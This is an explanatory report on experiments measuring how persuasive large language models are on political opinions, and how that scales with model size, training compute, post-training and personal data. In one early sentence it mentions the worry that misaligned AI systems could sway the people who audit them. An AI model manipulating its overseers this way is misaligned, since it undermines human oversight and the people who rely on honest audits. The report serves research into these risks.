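# How AI persuasiveness changes with model size, personal data and targeting

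## What do persuasion experiments on AI measure?

AI persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do with text written by a large language model. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Since 2023, social scientists have run many randomized experiments on AI persuasion, most of them about political opinions. People read text from a model or chat with one, and the researchers measure how much the participants' opinions change.

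Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) list some of the worries behind this research in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Campaigns with the best systems could beat rivals who have the better case, fraudsters would no longer need large staffs, and AI systems with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit them. These worries are mostly about whether future systems, far more capable than today's, will be far better at changing minds, especially the mind of one chosen person. Researchers can't test those systems yet, but they can vary the size of current models and how much information the models receive about the reader, then extrapolate from the trends.

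### One experiment, step by step

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of the standard kind between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. A participant went through these stages:

1. The researchers recruited her through Prolific, an online panel whose members take part in studies for pay. She passed a short writing test, consented and gave basic facts about herself.
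2. Software picked one political issue for her at random. She rated her agreement with a stance on it, on three items that each ran from 0 to 100, and explained her view in her own words.
3. A random draw put her in a persuasion group or in the control group. Further draws settled which model she would talk to, which rhetorical strategy it would follow and whether it would receive her personal data.
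4. In the persuasion group she chatted with a model that the researchers had instructed to win her over to the stance. She had to stay for two turns and could go on for ten. The average was seven turns and nine minutes.
5. She answered the same three items again.
6. The researchers compared the average second rating in the persuasion group with the average in the control group.

The random draw in stage 3 is the main reason these experiments can measure persuasion. Because chance alone decides who talks to the persuader, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the conversation. People who quit after the draw can bias this comparison, because those who leave may be the ones the argument failed to persuade. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent quit in these experiments. When the researchers used each quitter's first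 rating as the final one, as if the chat had no effect, their main findings held.

Some studies collect no first rating. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, asked 25,982 Americans for their opinion only once, after the message. This design is valid because randomization makes the groups comparable, but the estimates are noisier. People's opinions differ far more than a short text changes them, and a first rating lets the analyst subtract most of that difference. Without one, the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge.

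### What a percentage point is

The table below uses invented numbers for ten people. Each number rates agreement with the same policy stance, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

| Persuasion group, before | Persuasion group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| 45 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 85 | 70 | 75 |
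| 85 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| **Average 50** | **Average 62** | **Average 50** | **Average 52** |

The persuaded group rose by 12 points, and the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps because people reconsider when asked twice. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points. In this report, "persuasive effect" means the average difference in stated attitude, on the 0 to 100 scale, between people exposed to persuasion and a control group.

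An average effect of ten points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. In the table, one of the five people moved from below the midpoint to above it. The average would have been the same if all five had risen by 12, or if the first had risen from 15 to 75 and the other four had not moved. It could even have been the same with no conversions, if all the movement took place on one side of the midpoint. Researchers therefore have to count conversions separately. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that, among people who began opposed to the stance, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, in experiments where the average effect was about 14 points. That share includes anyone who would have changed sides without persuasion.

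Stating a gain as a percentage of an effect can also cause confusion. The summary of the *Levers* study reports that better prompting increased persuasiveness by as much as 27 percent. This is a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points on the scale, or a little over two points.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field since extended to October 2025, found that nearly all experiments take the second rating immediately after the exposure. The effect partly fades after that. In the *Levers* experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. Stated attitudes also differ from votes or purchases, and paid volunteers on survey panels differ from the general public.

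### Controls, messages and dialogues

Control groups in persuasion experiments can be passive or active. Participants in a passive control group receive no message and simply give their opinion, as in the single-message study. Those in an active control group do something similar to the treatment group, but neutral. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had their control participants chat with ChatGPT-4o about a topic outside politics, so both groups talked to a machine but it argued for a position in only one. An active control therefore removes any effect that a friendly chat itself has on people's answers. The choice of control probably matters little for a text that takes a minute to read, but it could matter more for a fifteen-minute conversation, so it is worth checking the controls before comparing two studies' figures.

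Many studies also compare the model with a person, for example through a human-written essay or a live debate. This comparison shows whether the model is more persuasive than a person, which it can be even if it barely changes anyone's views.

The treatment takes two main forms, static messages and dialogues. A static message is a single text that the participant cannot answer; in the single-message study it was 150 to 250 words long. A dialogue is a text conversation of several turns. Noels and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether dialogue persuades more than a message, although the largest direct comparison favours dialogue. Dialogues also take longer and contain more text, so comparing the two forms does not isolate the effect of being able to reply.

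### Size, compute and post-training

These studies use "larger" in two senses. The simpler one is having more parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The single-message study ranked models this way, and those whose size was public ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

The other meaning is training compute, the arithmetic spent on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards, hence the usual approximation:

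training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, the figure listed in the *Levers* study. Qwen1.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nine times as many parameters but was trained on only 3 trillion tokens, so its compute is 1.8 times that of Llama 3 8B. The slope of persuasiveness against parameters is therefore a different quantity from the slope against compute.

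Both numbers are guesses for the most capable commercial models, because their developers do not publish them. The *Levers* study relied largely on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization. The single-message study assumed 300 billion parameters for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models in early 2024, while unconfirmed reports put such models near 1.7 trillion. The pattern held when the study tried other values. Still, the points at the right-hand end of these graphs matter most for any forecast, and their positions are the least certain.

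If a large model persuades better than a small one, the cause might be its size or more careful post-training by its developer. Post-training is everything that follows pre-training and shapes how the model responds, including examples of good answers, feedback on bad ones, and sometimes training for a particular task. To separate the effects of size and post-training, researchers take open models straight from pre-training and post-train them all in the same way. The *Levers* study did this with 100,000 ordinary conversations from a public collection. Models trained this way are called chat-tuned, while developer post-trained models are used as the company released them, after post-training that outsiders cannot see. Researchers can study the effect of size by comparing chat-tuned models. Comparing commercial products shows how well those products persuade, but mixes the effects of size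 and post-training.

### Logarithms, diminishing returns and ceilings

The relation that most of the large studies fit between size and persuasion is logarithmic: each multiplication of size by ten adds the same number of points. As a formula, effect = a + b × log₁₀(size), where b is the gain per tenfold increase. This is a log-linear return. With invented numbers and b = 2:

| Parameters | Multiple of the first size | Persuasive effect | Parameters added for the last 2 points |
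|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | ×1 | 6 points | – |
| 10 billion | ×10 | 8 points | 9 billion |
| 100 billion | ×100 | 10 points | 90 billion |
| 1,000 billion | ×1,000 | 12 points | 900 billion |

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.6 points, whatever its starting size. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give the gain per 2.7-fold increase in size instead of per tenfold increase, so the same effect appears as a smaller slope. The single-message study reports 1.26 points per natural-log unit, which is 2.9 points per tenfold increase (1.26 × 2.303).

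The last column shows diminishing returns, since each further gain requires ten times as large an increase in model size as the one before. A ceiling is a stronger claim, because it means the effect cannot pass a certain level however large the model grows. The log-linear formula always has diminishing returns but has no ceiling. A logistic curve does have one, as it is S-shaped and flattens towards a fixed maximum. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the effect by a constant factor, so each increase adds more than the last.

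These curves are hard to distinguish using data. A power law with a factor of 1.25 per step gives 6, 7.5, 9.4 and 11.7 points for the four sizes in the table, while the log-linear curve gives 6, 8, 10 and 12. No survey of affordable size could confidently separate the two over this range. Two steps beyond it, the power law gives 18.3 points and the log-linear curve gives 16. Hackenburg and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared five curves on the single-message data. Four fitted about equally well on most criteria, with a log-logistic curve, which flattens out, somewhat ahead.

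The word "ceiling" needs care, because a logarithmic law does not imply one. The preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reported both a logarithmic law and an "imminent ceiling", but its case for the ceiling rested on a separate argument about why larger models did better. The journal version more cautiously describes an "effective ceiling" that models may soon reach, meaning that further gains would be too small to matter in practice.

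Nobody can rate a policy above 100, so if the average person starts at 50, no effect can exceed 50 points. The log-linear curve must flatten before reaching that limit, but getting there would take another 19 tenfold increases from the last row of the table. If effects level off sooner, it will be because arguments can move people only so far, and we can't find that point from the rating scale.

### Personalization, microtargeting and ordinary conversation

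Personalization means giving a model data about the recipient so that it can tailor its text to that person, such as by writing a new advertisement for one voter based on her age, party and job. Microtargeting means using personal data to decide which message each person or small group receives, as when a campaign has five finished advertisements and a rule for who sees which. Many authors use "microtargeting" for both. For example, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested personalization, as defined here, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They fed participants' data into GPT-4, which wrote a message for each participant while that person waited.

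The right comparison for a personalized message is the strongest generic message the same model can write without the personal data. Suppose that, compared with a control group that saw nothing, a personalized message moves people by 9 points and a generic one by 8.5. The personal data then accounts for only half a point of the 9-point effect.

Dialogue complicates this, because any conversation adapts to the participant. If she writes that she opposes a new rail line because her village would lose its bus, the model can reply about buses without having been given any data on her. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested customized messages and interactive exchanges separately, each against one generic message. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models extra information before or during the chat. At first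 this was the participant's opening rating and written explanation. Later it included nine further items such as age, education, party and trust in AI, which the researchers used to train the models and to pick the most promising of 12 or 20 candidate replies. The comparison models had none of this information but still read everything the participant typed. The experiments therefore measure how much the extra data adds to what people reveal about themselves in a few minutes of conversation. A small gain would not show that tailoring is useless, since both groups received some.

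## Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

In an early study, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (April 2024), five Claude models from three generations wrote arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics where few people hold settled views, such as the ethics of space exploration. People wrote arguments for the same claims, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated the claim again. Among both the small models and the large ones, each newer generation changed readers' ratings more than the one before. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model, changed them almost as much as the human writers did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

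Like any comparison of commercial products, this one can't separate the effects of size and post-training, and a new generation usually brings new training data as well. The researchers described a "scaling trend", but they ordered their models by generation, so the trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more parameters.

The ratings may also partly reflect politeness. Someone who has just read an argument about space ethics may raise their rating by a point because they think the researchers expect it. Anthropic listed this among the study's limitations. The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their ratings. That rules out random clicking as an explanation, but not politeness, because few people would change their answer about the freezing point of water to be polite.

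### Twenty-four models, one procedure

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their single-message experiment to vary mainly the size of the model. They took 22 open models from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, mostly with the same architecture and similar training text. The researchers post-trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. In an earlier pilot with 2,325 participants, they compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, each post-trained on a different public collection of such examples, with the version Meta had post-trained. All four were about equally persuasive. The researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which they could only use as the developers had released them.

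Each model wrote three messages for each of ten policy stances, in response to three slightly different requests for a persuasive text of about 200 words, for a total of 720 messages. The stances, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, included work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), assisted suicide for the terminally ill, tighter border restrictions and abolition of the electoral college. The human benchmark was ten messages, one per stance, that had persuaded people in an earlier experiment by Tappin and others.

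The researchers randomly assigned 75 percent of participants to read an AI message, 5 percent to read a human one and 20 percent to a control group that read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the stance on the 0 to 100 scale. The researchers divided the AI readers equally among four model size groups, so the number of readers per model varied widely. The last column is calculated from the assignment probabilities.

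| Size group | Parameters | Models | Readers per model, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 million to 7 billion | 14 | 350 |
| Medium | 9 to 40 billion | 6 | 810 |
| Large | 69 to 72 billion | 2 | 2,440 |
| Extra-large | unknown, assumed 300 billion | 2 | 2,440 |

Only about a dozen people read each message from a small model, so the estimate for any one small model is rough. Pooling the messages makes the overall analysis more precise. The researchers estimated each message's effect against the control group, then fitted one line relating all 720 estimates to the logarithm of model size. The fit accounts for the noise in each estimate and for the control group shared by all messages on the same issue.

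### How much size adds

The fitted line is:

persuasive effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ average size)

A message from an average-sized model moved readers 5.77 points towards the message's stance (95 percent confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). The effect grew by 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size. This equals about 0.9 points per doubling and 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3) per tenfold increase.

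Hackenburg and colleagues give the average model size as 37.9 billion parameters. This is the ordinary mean, and about two-thirds of it comes from the two closed models, at an assumed 300 billion each. If the researchers centred the data on the mean of the logarithms of model size, as their description of the method suggests, the 5.77-point effect applies to a model with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The slope is the same in both cases, so the fitted line is more reliable for comparing two sizes than for predicting the effect of one model.

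By the fitted line, a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, half the total effect of an average message. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the frontier models of early 2024 were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their conclusion rests more on direct comparisons. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 13B were not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. A non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality when only about 350 people read the smaller model's messages. Still, the direct comparisons and the line seem to disagree somewhat, possibly because the true curve flattens for the largest models.

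After accounting for model size, which message a reader got mattered much more than which model wrote it. Messages varied around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 3.42 points, compared with 0.98 for models. The typical difference between messages was also larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in model size.

The slope held when the analysis allowed for differences between model families, and also without the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages were often incoherent. Allowing the line to curve on the logarithmic scale did not improve the fit. The amount of training text predicted persuasiveness far less well than the number of parameters.

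### Why the journal version dropped the "law"

The main estimates are identical in the June 2024 preprint and the March 2025 version in PNAS, but the journal version makes weaker claims about them. Its title no longer mentions a log scaling law, only diminishing returns. The preprint's prediction that further scaling "will not much increase" persuasiveness became "may not much increase" in the journal abstract. The published text also mistakenly puts the frontier models below 300 billion parameters at one point, where the preprint has them above 300 billion.

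The journal version added a comparison of five curves, which fits its change of title. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted each curve directly to the participants' ratings. The table shows how far each curve is from the best one on two standard criteria, AIC and BIC. Both scores improve with a closer fit and worsen with every extra adjustable number in the curve, and BIC's penalty is heavier. The last column gives the average error when the researchers left one model out and used the curve to predict its result.

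| Curve | AIC, distance from best | BIC, distance from best | Error on left-out models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

Only one of the five curves, saturating growth, can clearly be ruled out. The two S-shaped curves, logistic and log-logistic, do best on AIC and on prediction, but the simpler log-linear curve comes second on BIC. The researchers did not preregister this comparison (commit to it publicly before seeing the data), and they call it exploratory. It is a reasonable basis for no longer calling the relationship a "law", but a weak one for choosing among the other four curves. That choice matters a great deal beyond the tested range. From 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, the log-logistic curve adds less than one point,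 whereas the log-linear curve adds 2.9.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have 300 billion parameters, a cautious lower bound. If the true figure is nearer 1.7 trillion, those two points move far to the right on the graph at the same height, so the curve has to be flatter. With the larger figure, the S-shaped curves fit better than the others by 15 to 25 points on AIC. If the size estimate is wrong, the study probably understated how much the gains in persuasiveness level off as models grow.

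There could also be an error in the opposite direction. The closed models went through their developers' own post-training, and if that made them less persuasive, the flattening would be partly an artefact. The researchers think this unlikely, because training a model to persuade less would probably damage its writing in general, and because both models complied fully with every request. Full compliance rules out refusals but not milder habits, such as a preference for balanced wording. The comparison with uniform post-training ends at 72 billion parameters.

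### Some issues respond more than others

The preprint analyzes how the results differed between issues, which the main text of the journal version leaves out. Messages on affirmative action had a small effect, and larger models added little. Messages on the privatization of veterans' healthcare had a much bigger effect, which grew more steadily with model size. Across the ten issues, the slope averaged 1.26 points per unit of the natural log of model size, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the slopes are normally distributed, the gain would be between 0.9 and 4.9 points per tenfold increase in model size for about two-thirds of issues.

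Hackenburg and colleagues offer two explanations for why the gain from model size differs across issues. Model size may matter more for some issues, even in proportional terms. Or each doubling of size may increase a message's effect by the same percentage on every issue, which would add more points where messages were already more persuasive. If so, issues with larger average effects should also gain more points from model size. The estimated correlation between the two is 0.35, but with only ten issues, its interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86, which is too wide to settle the question.

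For the ten issues, the researchers chose stances on which earlier work had shown that people could be persuaded, and on which neither Democrats nor Republicans were already close to one end of the scale. The participants leaned liberal, Democratic and female. The choice of issues and the makeup of the sample could each raise or lower the average effect without changing the shape of the curve, which the study was designed to measure. But the 5.77 points shouldn't be read as the effect a message would have on any given political question.

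### Why larger models did better

The researchers looked for a feature of the messages that could explain why larger models were more persuasive. They scored every message for length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and the proportion of moral and emotional words, but none of these significantly predicted which models persuaded best. A much cruder measure, which they called task completion, did. It gives a message one point each for having mostly correct spelling and grammar, being mostly about the assigned issue, and mostly arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8 percent of the judgements. GPT-4 agreed with the human scores 96 percent of the time, so the team used it to score the whole set.

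Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 for task completion did not persuade anyone, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. This is partly because a fluent message on the right issue that argues for the wrong side scores 2, and it presumably pushes readers away from the stance it was meant to promote. Larger models made fewer of these mistakes, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo had perfect scores. When the researchers added the task-completion score to their main analysis, the slope for size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant, while the score still predicted persuasiveness.

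The team used this finding to argue for a ceiling on persuasiveness. If larger models persuade better only because they complete the writing task more often, a model that always completes it has nothing more to gain from size. Frontier models had already reached that point, so still larger ones should do no better. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to expecting a ceiling was not knowing why larger models persuade more, and task completion was supposed to explain why.

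The shape of the data gives this explanation some support. If models become able to write a clean 200-word argument at around a few billion parameters, persuasiveness should rise through that range and then level off, which would produce an S-shaped curve. But the evidence that a perfect score means persuasiveness has reached a ceiling is much weaker than the evidence that incoherent messages fail to persuade.

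If the researchers' explanation is right, larger models are more persuasive because they complete the task better. Adjusting for task completion means comparing models that make equally few mistakes, which removes this benefit of size. The slope should therefore shrink, and it did. But it would also shrink if task completion were only correlated with the real cause. Larger models also know more facts, pick better examples and order their arguments more sensibly, while small models are bad at all of this and drift off topic. Any score that separates small models from large ones will also reflect these other differences. The researchers note in the journal version that neither size nor task completion was randomly assigned, so some unmeasured factor could be behind both. This analysis, like the comparison of curves, was not preregistered.

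The bigger problem is that the measure consists of three yes-or-no questions that any competent schoolchild's essay would pass. A dull, vague argument and a brilliant one both score 3, so the score can't register any improvement once a model gets full marks. The perfect scores of frontier models therefore show that one source of gains has run out, but not whether others exist. None of the other features the researchers tested measures how good the evidence is or how well the argument answers a likely objection. A better test would take only messages with full marks, have readers or experts grade their quality on a fine scale, and check whether quality still rises with model size and still predicts persuasion.

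In the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues call task completion a "potential mediator" and say the inference is tentative. Bocconi University, Röttger's employer, was less careful in its public announcement. It attributed the frontier models' advantage simply to writing legible, on-target messages more often, and wrote that "if we know the ceiling, we can prepare". The study gives good reason to expect smaller gains from further increases in model size, but it only suggests where those gains would stop.

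### What the single-message result covers

The researchers did not train any model to persuade, and they used plain requests without advice on tactics, so that the results would apply to the general-purpose models people actually use. They estimate a ceiling of around 12 points across issues without that training or advice, and say this may be a lower bound on what a single message can achieve. Later work supports this, at least for small models in conversation. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), which announced the *Levers* experiments, very small open models can become as persuasive as huge proprietary ones after suitable training.

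The single-message study also suggests that a persuasive model need not cost much to build. Ten thousand public examples were enough to match Meta's own post-training, and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters wrote messages about as persuasive as the human benchmark. If large models have little persuasive advantage, restricting access to them does less to protect people from propaganda.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that Hackenburg's study is also limited because its most advanced models date from 2024 and participants saw only one message. Hackenburg's team also thought it plausible that larger models have persuasive abilities they can't use in a 200-word text but could use in, for example, a longer conversation.

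### Pooling other studies

Pooling studies that used different models is another way to look for an effect of model capability. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, collected experiments that compared a model's persuasion directly with a human's. Seven studies met their strict criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, the models and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09).

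The researchers grouped the comparisons by model: five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used versions of GPT-4 and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. No two groups differed significantly. Relative to human persuaders, the GPT-3 group did 0.06 standard deviations worse than the GPT-4 group, with an interval from 0.25 worse to 0.12 better. This interval is too wide to rule out the gains that the single-message study found. If we assume, for illustration, that attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on the 0 to 100 scale, a gain of 2.9 points is about 0.12 standard deviations, well within the interval.

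Comparing models with people is also an odd way to measure the effect of model size, because each study uses different people. A more persuasive model can look no better if the people it is compared with are also more persuasive. In one study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed with people paid to persuade, whereas the GPT-3 studies compared short texts.

When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model, format and subject together, the older GPT-3 group was 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than the GPT-4 group, a statistically significant difference. The researchers warn that this result may be overfitting, meaning that the analysis has fitted chance features of the data. It estimates six coefficients from twelve comparisons. The effects of format and model are also hard to separate, because every GPT-3 comparison used a single message and every Claude comparison used a dialogue. The GPT-3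 and GPT-4 groups overlap in both format and subject only for single messages about health, where the GPT-3 texts are pro-vaccination messages and the GPT-4 texts come from one study of storytelling.

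## Do larger models persuade more in conversation?

The single-message study left open whether size matters more in a longer exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of size in conversation in their *Levers* experiments, released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December. They found that larger models persuade more when all the models go through the same post-training, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.8 points. Among the models that companies offer, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

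### Three experiments and seventeen models

The first experiment, in the winter of 2024–25, had 29,560 participants and compared 13 models. The second, in March and April 2025, had 27,605 participants and mainly tested ways of training a model to persuade. The third, in April and May, had 19,812 participants and used the newest commercial models. The 76,977 participants came from only 42,357 different Prolific accounts, so the total counts some people more than once.

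Most of the study's evidence on size comes from ten of its 707 political issues. For the first experiment, the researchers picked ten stances from YouGov polls, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, on which the public was not already close to agreeing. One was that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Another was that it should strip citizenship from minors who leave to join terrorist organizations. The researchers used the other 697 stances, which came from YouGov topics and from GPT-4o, mainly in the later experiments.

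The first experiment randomly assigned 75 percent of participants to a persuasive conversation, 5 percent to a persuasive message and 20 percent to the control group. Most of the control group chatted with a model about topics such as cats or digital books, and the rest read a non-political text. More participants talked to the larger models, with 663 talking to the smallest one and 6,686 to GPT-4o. The persuading model was also randomly assigned one of eight rhetorical strategies for each participant, and half the conversations used personal data. The estimate for each model is an average over all these variations.

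The scaling analysis covers 17 models with no special training in persuasion. The researchers chat-tuned ten of them, all open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families, using the same procedure. The other seven were post-trained by their developers: two Qwen chat models, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. If the estimate for Grok-3 is right, its training used about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest Qwen model's.

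### Three estimates of the slope

The researchers compared each model with the control group in its own experiment, which gave 22 estimates for 17 models because some models appeared in more than one experiment. They then fitted a line relating the estimates to the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The method accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate, limits the influence of outliers and allows each experiment its own baseline.

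| Models in the fit | Estimates | Points per tenfold compute | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned | 12 | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developer post-trained | 10 | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered only the fit to all models. They added the separate fits later, although the fit to chat-tuned models best isolates the effect of size. Weighting the sample to match the UK census by age, sex and education made no real difference to the results.

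The next table lists the ten chat-tuned models of the first experiment in order of compute. The last column, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how far each result is from the chat-tuned line.

| Model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
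| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.9 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 720 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6,300 | 8.0 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 36,450 | 8.7 | −0.1 |

The smallest model hardly changed people's views (the interval for its effect just includes zero), while the largest moved them by almost nine points. The two largest models are both Llamas, so part of the trend could come from another advantage of that family, such as better training text. That can't explain the whole trend, because persuasiveness also rises with size within each family.

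### Why commercial models cannot isolate size

Commercial models differ in post-training as well as size, so comparing them can overstate or understate the effect of size on persuasiveness. A developer may have trained its largest model to give fuller answers, which could make it more persuasive, or to be more cautious, which could cancel out the gain from size.

Two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, tested in the same experiment, show how big this problem is. The version the researchers chat-tuned themselves moved people by 6.3 points, and the version Alibaba post-trained moved them by 8.7. On the trend line for chat-tuned models, that 2.4-point gap corresponds to about a twentyfold increase in compute, even though both versions share the same pre-training.

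A second problem is that the compute estimates for these models are rough. The study's main table puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a table in its supplement still lists a figure four times as high. The figure for GPT-4.5 is based on remarks by industry insiders that it used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. The range of compute is also narrower. The largest developer post-trained model used about 360 times as much as the smallest, compared with more than 5,000 times for the chat-tuned models.

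The interval for the commercial models' slope, −1.18 to 1.85, includes both zero and the chat-tuned slope of 1.83, so these models alone don't show that size has stopped mattering at the frontier. In a direct comparison, the commercial slope was lower by 1.39 points per tenfold increase (interval 0.11 to 2.72). This difference is statistically significant, but developers' post-training choices might explain it just as well as a real flattening.

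### One model, two versions

The third experiment compared four commercial models without any persuasion training.

| Model | Estimated compute (10²⁵ operations) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 21 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 46 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 | 8.62 |

The most persuasive model was a newer version of GPT-4o, and the least persuasive was an older version. Grok-3, with about twelve times the estimated compute, did only slightly better than the older GPT-4o. The older version scored nearly the same in all three experiments (8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 points), so the gap between the two versions is unlikely to come from one unusual measurement.

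Hackenburg and colleagues put the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o at 3.50 points and conclude that post-training can easily outweigh scale. They compare it with predictions from the line through all models, which are a gain of 1.59 points for a model with ten times the compute of today's frontier and 3.19 for one with a hundred times. However, the 3.50 figure includes conversations in which a separate model picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies. Without those, the gap is 3.15 points (interval 2.32 to 3.99), almost exactly the prediction for a hundredfold increase. That prediction is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2.1 to 4.3, and the line for chat-tuned models predicts 3.7. A safer conclusion is that one update to GPT-4o increased persuasiveness about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would.

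An update can matter that much because post-training can directly change habits that affect persuasion, such as how many facts a model brings up. Extra compute has a logarithmic return. Each tenfold increase adds 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase adds only 3.2. Training compute counts only pre-training, and the researchers assume that both versions used the same amount, so the line predicts the same effect for both. The effect of anything OpenAI changed afterwards shows up as distance from the line. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, and the versions may also differ in pre-training.

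The preprint's abstract used the words "Contrary to popular concerns" to introduce the finding that post-training and prompting matter more than scale. Hackenburg and colleagues cut that phrase from the accepted version, though their scaling estimates stayed the same. They predict the gains of future frontier models from a line fitted to all 17 models, but the commercial frontier models on their own have a slope of only 0.32. The next tenfold increase in scale should add much less than 1.59 points if that lower slope reflects a real flattening, or about 1.8 points if post-training has hidden the effect of size.

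### A line or a curve

To check whether the gains level off, the researchers fitted both a straight line against the logarithm of compute and a generalized additive model, a flexible curve that can bend to follow the data, to each group of models. A flexible curve nearly always follows the data more closely than a line, so they compared how well each fit predicted results that weren't used to make it. As in the single-message study, they left out one result at a time and predicted it from the rest. They scored each fit by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the left-out results, so a higher total means better prediction.

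For all models together, the line scored 0.5 higher than the curve, effectively a tie given the standard error of 2.5. The line scored 1.2 higher for the commercial models (standard error 0.5). For the chat-tuned models, the curve scored 2.5 higher (standard error 1.3), just short of two standard errors. The researchers had decided to keep the line unless the curve was significantly better, so they kept it in all three cases.

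This is good evidence that a straight line fits the tested range reasonably well, but not that the gains continue at the same rate. With only 12 chat-tuned estimates, the comparison would miss any moderate bend, and results from the one group of models that all had the same post-training leaned towards a bend.

The results for chat-tuned models suggest that the curve might flatten as compute increases. The three smallest models all fall below the line, while the largest sits on it. Persuasiveness rose by about 3.1 points per tenfold increase in compute from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, and by about 1.4 from there to Llama 3 405B. Both numbers are rough, since each depends on only two models and on a dividing point chosen after seeing the results. They are consistent with the S-shaped curves that performed slightly better in the single-message study.

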